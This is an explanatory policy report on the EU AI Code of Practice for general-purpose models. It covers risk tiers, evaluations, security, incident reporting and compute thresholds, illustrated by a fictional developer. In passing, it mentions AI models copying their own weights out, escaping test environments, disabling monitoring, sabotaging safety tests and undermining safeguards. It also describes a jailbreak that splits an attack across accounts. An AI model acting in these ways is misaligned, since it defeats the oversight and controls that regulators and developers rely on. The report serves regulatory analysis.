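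The appendix also covers the people who run the tests. A team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the field, shown for example by a doctorate or three years of relevant work. It also needs enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need enough time as well, and the chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, but the AI Office can compare a company's schedule with it, and a company that allows three days for a new kind of test will need to justify that choice.

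After testing, the signatory works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be in words, such as "moderate", in a grid of likelihood and impact, or in percentages and euros. This freedom is sensible, since nobody can calculate the annual probability of a biological attack with much confidence. But it makes companies' estimates hard to compare, because one may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical".

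The assessment continues after release. The company gathers information through methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and monitoring of public forums. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers who test commercial models have often worried about losing their accounts or legal threats, so this protection could produce evidence that companies would not find themselves.

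### Outside evaluators and the exemption for similar models

Before releasing a model, a signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The definition does not specify what share of an evaluator's income must come from the company to count as financial dependence, which may matter in a small field where a few developers are the main customers.

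A company that cannot find a suitable evaluator is exempt from outside testing only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. This reduces the incentive to search half-heartedly, but only if the company adjusts its judgement by a meaningful amount.

The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model", judged against an older reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company automatically meets the knowledge requirement for its own models,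 but would rarely meet it for a competitor's closed model.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

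The company must leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model. It compares the models one risk at a time, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyber offence risk. If the reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The exemption spares developers from repeating work that would teach them little. A company that makes a smaller, cheaper version of a large model should not need a second round of outside testing for every risk. It still has to identify risks and run benchmarks to show that it meets the exemption's conditions.

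Two features of the rule on reference models could cause trouble. First, models from before July 2025 can serve as references although they never went through the code's procedure, so the starting point may be poorly understood. Second, a similar model that has gone through its own assessment can become the reference for the next one. The appendix does not expressly prevent a chain of small increases in capability, each of which looks immaterial, from ending at a model much more capable than the first. An attentive regulator would ask for a comparison with the oldest model in the chain as well as the latest.

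### Tiers, margin and decision

The company now compares its findings with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four specified risks, the criteria must include systemic risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, though it may also include other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. Without this rule, a model could pass the top tier and the company's Framework would set no further limit. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

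When a model reaches a tier, the company needs the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that tier. Reaching the tier does not in itself bar the model from the market. The company then judges whether the model is acceptable based on both its abilities and the strength of the safeguards.

The signatory must add a safety margin that allows for three possibilities. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users give it better tools. The tests may have understated its abilities. The safeguards may fail because people find ways around them or the model itself undermines them. The code does not specify the size of the margin, but the signatory should consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

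A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Use includes the company's own internal use. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must take the necessary steps, which can include delaying release, restricting access, or recalling a model already on the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

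Commitment 5 covers safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, and a separate commitment covers model theft. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get past a model's refusals. The code lists options that include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages, but it does not require any particular one. If a company relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, its evaluators must test that safeguard under attack.

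### An invented model from start to finish

Marlow, a fictional developer, is about to release a model called Marlow 4. Its predecessor could find and exploit known software flaws, which put it in the first tier for cyber offence in Marlow's Framework. Marlow had forecast that it would pass the second tier within six to twelve months.

Marlow defines the second tier through a test on 50 simulated company networks. A model reaches the tier if it takes control of at least 20 of them without human help. The model gets ten attempts at each network and needs only one to succeed, so a single unlucky run does not distort the score. A third tier covers attacks on well-defended industrial networks. Marlow 4 fails at all of these attacks, so the company has at least one tier its model has not reached.

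Marlow sets a safety margin of five networks because earlier models became able to take about three more in the months after release, as users built better tools, and outside evaluators have typically beaten Marlow's own testers by two. It will therefore treat the second tier as reached at 15 networks. To allow for safeguards that fail, Marlow also requires that attackers using a second-tier model with its safeguards switched on be unable to take more than two networks.

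In its main scenario, a professional criminal group uses the model against hospitals. Marlow's own testers imitate such a group, using the same kind of software tools, and capture 12 networks. An independent security firm, given 20 business days and a version of the model without safeguards, captures 16.

| Test | Networks captured, out of 50 | Result under Marlow's Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 6 | First tier |
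| Marlow 4, own testers | 12 | Below the adjusted limit of 15 |
| Marlow 4, outside evaluators | 16 | Treated as second tier |
| Marlow 4 with first safeguards | 7 | Not acceptable, limit is 2 |
| Marlow 4 with revised safeguards | 1 | Acceptable |

The higher score counts because a capable criminal group might do as well as the outside firm. That score is between 15 and 20, so Marlow cannot release the model with its existing safeguards. Marlow also restricts its own staff's use of the model while it works on the problem.

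Marlow adds a filter for requests that look like attacks and trains the model to refuse them. The evaluators get past both in 7 networks by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. Marlow then links related accounts and limits long automated sessions to customers whose identity it has checked. In the next round, the evaluators capture one network. Marlow repeats its risk analysis and judges the cyber risk acceptable. Before it can release the model and explain the decision in a Model Report, it must also judge the other three specified risks, any further systemic risk it has found, and the overall risk to be acceptable.

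The outside firm beat Marlow's own testers by four networks, twice the difference it had allowed for, so the next version of Marlow's Framework should have a wider margin. Marlow also has to forecast when it will pass the third tier. If a researcher later publishes a jailbreak that opens eight networks, the reasoning behind the release no longer holds, and Marlow has to reassess the model and perhaps restrict it.

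If Marlow later sells a smaller version of Marlow 4 with the same safeguards, the exemption for similar models may apply. The smaller version would have to score no higher than Marlow 4 on benchmarks and create no new route to harm. The company could then skip the outside evaluation for cyber offence, but it would still have to document why.

### The problem of self-set limits

If Marlow had set its second tier at 30 networks instead of 20, a score of 16 would have been well within the limit, even with the same margin, and the company could have released the model with its old safeguards. The tests would have been just as rigorous. The outcome would differ only because Marlow had chosen a different number, and the code does not specify a correct one.

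The central weakness of the procedure is that companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. ALLAI raised this when the code appeared. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point and adds that other people may tolerate less risk. The company gains from an early release, while much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on hospitals and patients who had no say in the decision.

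CSET partly defends this approach, arguing that companies must fix their tiers in advance and so cannot relax them when a release is near. It adds that acceptable risk thresholds were almost universally undefined in the industry before the code, so even a self-chosen limit was progress. The second point is sound, but the first is overstated. A company has to confirm its Framework only two weeks before release, and it may update the document as appropriate. Marlow could see a score of 16 and then raise its tier to 30. It could not hide the change, because the changelog must explain it and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days. This protection works only if someone at the AI Office reads the changelog and objects.

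Marlow must also justify its criteria by showing in the Framework how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. It would need to explain why a model that can seize 24 corporate networks out of 50 requires no new safeguards, which would be hard to defend. However, the glossary does not define "acceptable". Acceptance criteria are the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, so a company's justification can be circular. A justification helps an outsider find weak reasoning, but it does not settle a disagreement between people who reason well and tolerate different amounts of risk.

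The code also requires the "state of the art" for the Framework as a whole and for evaluation, risk modelling and estimation. The glossary defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the method that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. Because the code requires more than that, a company cannot defend a poor method by saying that all its competitors use it.

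The tiers need only be "appropriate", a looser term that can include best practice. The recitals narrow the difference, since signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A lower standard is enough only where it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. But the state of the art is much more useful for deciding how to measure a danger than for deciding how much of it to allow. Marlow can use scientific methods to find out whether its model captures 12 networks or 16, but those methods can't settle whether society should accept 16. The AI Office can use the word "governance" in the definition to argue against a company whose limits are far looser than those of its most careful competitor, though this argument gets weaker if all companies loosen their limits together.

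Signatories must also interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Siméon Campos, who leads the non-profit SaferAI, argues in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that the code is hard to game because its detailed measures serve a general commitment to keep risk acceptable. A company that follows each measure to the letter but defeats the overall aim has not kept its commitment.

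This answer works well against companies acting in bad faith. If Marlow set its second tier at 50 networks out of 50, the limit would serve no purpose, and the AI Office could reject it without setting a number of its own. The answer is weaker in ordinary cases, where one careful company chooses 20 and another chooses 30, because both can claim to serve the code's purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of the safeguards. Companies choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify the choice, which helps the rules adapt but encourages different interpretations and makes enforcement harder.

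The chairs could have written common limits into the text, but probably not good ones in 2025. Aviation regulators can set numerical targets for the failure of aircraft parts because they have decades of data. AI developers had no comparable record, and their tests differed from one another's. A bad common limit could also have done harm by giving companies official permission to take risks up to that limit.

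That explains why the chairs left the choice to companies, but it does not justify leaving it with them indefinitely. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. The code at least makes each company respond to that uncertainty with tiers, forecasts and reasons that the AI Office can compare. The AI Office is the only body guaranteed to see every signatory's Framework unredacted, so it is well placed to notice where careful companies agree. Under the recitals, signatories must read the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish minimum tiers for the four specified risks without waiting for a redraft of the code, starting with cyber offence, where tests are easiest to repeat.

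## July 2025: what the code requires on security, reporting and incidents

The first five commitments of the Safety and Security chapter lead a company to decide whether its model is safe enough. The other five help keep that decision sound and let the AI Office check it. They require a signatory to protect its model from theft, send the AI Office its reasons for going ahead with the model, make particular people responsible for risk, report serious incidents and keep records.

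### Which attackers the defences must stop

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the copy without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Commitment 6 therefore covers theft, leaks and other unauthorised access. It applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. The Act does not specify these attackers, but Samwald and colleagues define a minimum. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, such as disgruntled employees, industrial spies, senior managers and AI models that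 copy their own weights out of the company.

This minimum resembles level 3 on the RAND scale and, like that level, leaves out the most capable states. The code also requires companies to add "other expected threat actors", based on what their models can do now or may soon do. A company whose model could help build weapons would find it hard to argue that no government would want to steal it. But the company decides which attackers to expect, and it has a reason to leave states out, because it must show that its defences can stop any attacker it includes.

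Appendix 4 lists the defences in five groups:

| Group | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, phishing filters, regular software updates |
| Protection of unpublished weights | A register of every device that holds a copy, strong encryption, restricted access to data centres |
| Control of software and people with access to the weights | Access rights checked at least every six months, security reviews of code, limits on the rate of output |
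| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, rewards for people who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, a team that responds to alerts |

Limiting output works because weights are very large files. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and an interface lets out at most a gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy them.

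Each security measure has an objective. A company may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems are organised differently. It must justify the change in its Model Report. It may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. The AI Office needs its own security specialists to judge whether a substitute is as good as the original measure.

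The code is less strict about outside security reviews than about outside tests of the model. The objective for independent security reviews applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that overestimates its own security team could therefore wrongly decide that it needs no outside review.

The code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model anyone can download for free, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the code does not specify which capabilities to compare. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at biology, and a thief interested in weapons would still want it. Since signatories must interpret the code in light of its purpose, they should compare dangerous capabilities one by one. The exemption will cover more models as downloadable ones improve.

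### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report contains a signatory's case for releasing a particular model. Under Commitment 7 it has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
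- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the safeguards and their known limitations, the Security Goal and the defences that meet it
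- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ

The company also describes how it wants the model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company must report discoveries that could change the wider risk picture, such as a much cheaper training method or signs that humans can no longer easily follow the model's written reasoning.

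The second item makes the report useful after release. If a company writes that its case would fail once someone found a reliable way around its filters, the AI Office knows what to look for. The company has to update the report when such a condition occurs.

The random samples let the AI Office see what happened in a test instead of relying on a score. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because a software fault stopped its tools from working, and the score would be the same. The company cannot choose the most flattering examples, but five samples may be too few to reveal a problem. If a fault affected one run in ten, five random samples would have only about a 41 per cent chance of including an affected run, while 50 would have a chance above 99 per cent. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should for an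 important test.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they document biological risk. Their methods, baselines and formats therefore differ, which makes the results hard to compare. The paper also finds that evaluations concentrate on ordinary public release and give less consistent attention to settings such as trusted access programmes. A standard format for the most important tests would make results easier to compare, even if companies remained free to run others.

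A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may send the full version up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any information about changes to the wider risk picture. The AI Office would then have the signatory's conclusions at release, but might wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

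A company can meet the deadline by submitting its report on release day, and the code does not require it to wait for a reply. The AI Office therefore reviews most models after their release. This avoids long delays for companies, and the AI Office does not have to approve every model. But it works poorly for models whose weights the company publishes, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

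For its most capable models on the market, a signatory has to send an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

A company must also update the report within a reasonable time after any event that calls for a new assessment, which can include a better test exposing a flaw in the old one. If the company changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. In every case, it must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

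### What the public can read

Under Commitment 10, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text without redactions | Summary where necessary |
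| Model Report | Full text, with redactions only where national security law requires them | Summary where necessary, with high-level results and safeguards |
| Detailed architecture, test records and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |
| Serious incident reports | Within fixed deadlines | No duty to publish |

The national security exception could limit what the most important reports contain. For example, a company that uses classified information about nuclear weapons to test a model may be unable to give the results to a foreign regulator.

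The code also leaves unclear when a public summary is necessary. The better argument is that most new frontier models would need one, because outside researchers often find errors that a company and a small regulator miss, which makes publication part of assessing the risk. The code expressly excuses models that are similarly safe or safer, which suggests that the chairs expected summaries for the others. A company could still argue that publication adds nothing because the AI Office already has the full report.

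Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. These records would let the AI Office investigate a problem that appears long after the staff who built the model have left.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 concerns the people who manage risk. Measure 8.1 divides their work into four responsibilities and describes one way to assign them. A company that follows all four parts of this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

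| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run the business that creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it | At least one executive with no responsibility for that business |
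| Assurance | Telling the board or an independent body whether the process works | A party such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

The code leaves responsibility for risk with people who can act on it, such as the head of research, who can stop a training run or move engineers to a safety problem. The head of research usually also wants the model released, and the code gives a second executive the job of monitoring those responsible for risk. It does not give the second executive a veto over releases or require a direct line to the board. If both executives report to a chief executive who wants an early launch, the second executive may have little influence.

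Small and medium-sized companies face lighter requirements. For instance, one board member can take on oversight, and the board can provide assurance by periodically reviewing the process. Any company may choose a different structure if it shows that the structure covers all four responsibilities.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification. The report asks how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring the interpretation that gives a rule practical effect). It then compares the measures with good practice in other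 safety-critical industries and suggests implementation priorities, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The principle of practical effect counts against arrangements that exist only on paper, such as appointing a risk executive without providing staff, computing power or access to test results. Measure 8.2 supports this reading, since it requires the board to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, but it is not clear whether a research report of this kind counts as such guidance.

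### Protection for staff who report risks

Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples include managers who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Another example is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy.

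The list also includes a promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The promise covers people who gained the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace.

The chairs listed this protection as an example of a healthy culture, so a company could claim to meet the measure in other ways. The wording also leaves it unclear whether an employee who goes to a newspaper is protected, because it covers anyone "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. Separate EU law on whistleblowers still applies.

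The AI Office has since opened a dedicated channel of the kind the chairs asked for. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity helps less when only five people in a company know about a problem, because managers can guess who reported it. A firm ban on retaliation would still be useful in these cases.

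### The deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 turns this into fixed periods, which depend on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
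| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. The company need only suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely. This timing could reward a company that avoids looking for incidents. To counter this, the code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems.

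The first report states when the incident happened, who suffered harm, the chain of events, which model was involved and how, and what the company has done or recommends. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it has found. It keeps its records for at least five years.

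According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this with its reporting template. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025 and says its fields follow Commitment 9. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance in September 2025 on the separate rules for high-risk systems, but it does not cover the duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models. A company that offers both a model and a high-risk system built on it may therefore have to report one event under two regimes.

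### An invented hospital attack

Marlow, the fictional developer, has now released Marlow 4. On Monday 1 March 2027, a criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital network and lock patient records. Marlow first learns of the attack on Friday 12 March, when the hospital's investigators send it logs that match several customer accounts.

Marlow first has to decide which deadline applies. The hospital is restoring its records from backups, so the disruption is serious but not irreversible. If it were irreversible, Marlow would have to report by Sunday 14 March, because the code counts calendar days, not business days. The attack is still a serious cybersecurity breach, so Marlow must report it by 17 March.

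The day after Marlow files it, the hospital reveals that a patient died during a transfer to another city, and that doctors suspect the delay contributed. The code allows ten days to report a death, but it is debatable whether they run from 12 March, when Marlow learned that its model was involved in the attack, or from 18 March, when it learned that the attack may have caused a death. The code refers to awareness of the model's involvement "in the incident", which favours the earlier date. Marlow takes the cautious view and reports the death by 22 March.

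| Date in 2027 | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The attack takes place | No deadline starts yet |
| 12 March | Marlow learns of its model's likely involvement | The reporting period begins |
| 17 March | Marlow sends its first report | Five days for a cybersecurity breach |
| 22 March | Marlow reports the death | Ten days, counted from 12 March |
| 14 April | Marlow sends an update | Four weeks after the first report |
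| 30 April | Marlow resolves the incident | The four-weekly updates end |
| 29 June | Last day for the final report | 60 days after resolution |

The code counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Marlow therefore has to do more than close the criminals' accounts. It finds that the group had rented accounts from customers whose identities Marlow had already checked, so it tightens those checks, tests the new safeguards and updates its Model Report.

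Marlow itself decides when the incident is resolved. It could declare this too early to stop the updates, but then its final report, which must explain the root cause, would also be due sooner. If Marlow still did not understand the cause by then, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that the incident was resolved.

### Near misses and models that are still in testing

If the hospital's firewall had stopped the attack, Marlow would have had a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A company may have to review its Framework or update its Model Report after one, and data on related near misses belongs in the final report on a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore learn of near misses late, or not at all if the company decides that they do not undermine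 its case for release.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies the same gap for models that behave in unintended ways but cause no measurable harm. A narrow rule would be workable, for example a 15-day reporting deadline when a model gets out of a test environment or disables its monitoring. These events show that a safeguard has failed, and the AI Office would learn more from them before anyone is hurt. A rule that covered every odd output would overwhelm the office with trivial reports.

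It is less clear whether the reporting rules cover events before release. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", which the chairs define to include development before a model reaches the market. The five-day category also includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, which could easily happen in a laboratory. But TNW notes that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point.

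The question arose in practice in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the exclusion probably puts this breach outside the reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. As MLex (2026) explains, the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, and it is unclear how the law treats a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

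There is a good argument that such a model is no longer in a laboratory test, whatever its developer intended, because the exclusion makes most sense for work that does not affect outsiders. That argument would not apply to a dangerous event that stays inside the company. A developer could use a model internally for months, discover that it had sabotaged a safety test, and fix the problem before release. The code requires the company to judge the risks of internal use acceptable, but the company does not have to send a Model Report until it places the model on the market. Until then, the AI Office may have the company's Framework, but it has no guarantee of seeing whether the company followed it.

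## July 2025: how the Commission's guidelines decide which models are covered

The Safety and Security chapter matters only to companies that provide a model with systemic risk, and the Act does not fully settle which companies those are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out eight days after the code and explain how the Commission interprets the Act on this question. They do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The AI Office consulted on a working draft in April and May 2025, and several rules changed before the final version.

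### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly, so the Commission uses a rough test. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

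The number is based on a recital in the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should be considered general. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. The recital does not define "large", so the Commission looked at eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

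The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed a threshold of 10^22, ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the models behind that figure were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

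A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, which is above the compute threshold. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. In April, the AI Office called the threshold a rebuttable presumption. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final text has only an "indicative criterion" and no longer mentions presumptions at this level.

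The April draft listed a model trained only on code among its examples of models probably out of scope, on the grounds that coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and treat code as a kind of text. This smaller change seems sensible and could matter for safety, because a model that writes software well may also be good at breaking into it.

Most of the Commission's examples are easy to classify, such as models for playing chess, forecasting the weather or sharpening images. A model built for chemists that also answers everyday questions is much harder to classify, and the guidelines contain no measure of generality that would settle the question.

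### Counting towards 10^25

The Act's threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. For large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

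| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, by a factor of almost four |

A company can also count operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A company running 10,000 chips, each at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

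The simple formula would overstate the training compute of "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, if it counted all their parameters. For example, a sparse model might have a trillion parameters but use only 40 billion for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but multiplying by all its parameters would give a figure 25 times higher.

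For the 10^23 test, a company counts only the operations that directly update the model. For the 10^25 test, the Act uses cumulative compute, and the Commission generally expects companies to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used outside training runs.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other operations that update the model | Evaluations and red-teaming |
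| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |

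The entries on synthetic data and parent models count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it, however large. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text written by its own model with 400 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total of 9.8 × 10^24 is just under the threshold. If the company had generated twice as much text and discarded the worse half, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If it had made the text public, only the 1.8 × 10^24 operations for training the small model would count, even though that model could be equally capable.

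A company's estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent, and the company must document its assumptions. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 without knowing it. Some margin is unavoidable when companies estimate before training begins, but it makes the 10^25 threshold less exact than it looks.

### Telling the Commission, and arguing with it

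A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies usually know in advance, because they allocate computing power before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 operations. Developers whose estimates are lower must keep tracking their total. For example, if the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model later plans fine-tuning and synthetic data that will add 4 × 10^24 operations, the two weeks begin when it knows that the total will reach 1.03 × 10^25.

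In the notification, the company gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number. Companies file the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform they also use for incident reports and Model Reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the company.

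With its notification, a company can argue that its model should, as an exception, not be classified as a model with systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof and can make two kinds of argument.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning it is not among the most advanced models of the day. The company supports this with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools. The Commission will then consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. The standard changes as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations might have been among the leaders when the legislature chose the threshold, but if later leaders used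 fifty times as much compute, its developer would have a good case.

The other argument a company can make is that its model is highly capable but still poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't let the company rely on its safeguards, the most obvious support for this claim, because a model that is safe only thanks to its safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing. This is the right approach, since otherwise a company could use good safety work to escape the rules that require it.

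If the Commission intends to reject the company's arguments, it sends the company a draft decision and hears its response before deciding. The Commission gives reasons either way, but the guidelines set no deadline for the decision. The duties apply in the meantime, so a company that wants to release its model next month still has to do most of the safety work. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

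If the Commission has instead designated a model below the threshold, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

### One model from the first training run onwards

Developers usually keep changing a model after they first train it. They fine-tune it, train it to reason at greater length, shrink it and release it again under a new name. The guidelines treat all these versions as one model. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the same company later does to it, before or after release.

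In April, the AI Office planned to treat a company's modification of its own model as a separate model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold (about 3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk). The final version has no such limit for the original developer, so the company can update one set of documents instead of starting again. This also prevents a company from staying below 10^25 operations by dividing its training into stages and calling each a separate model.

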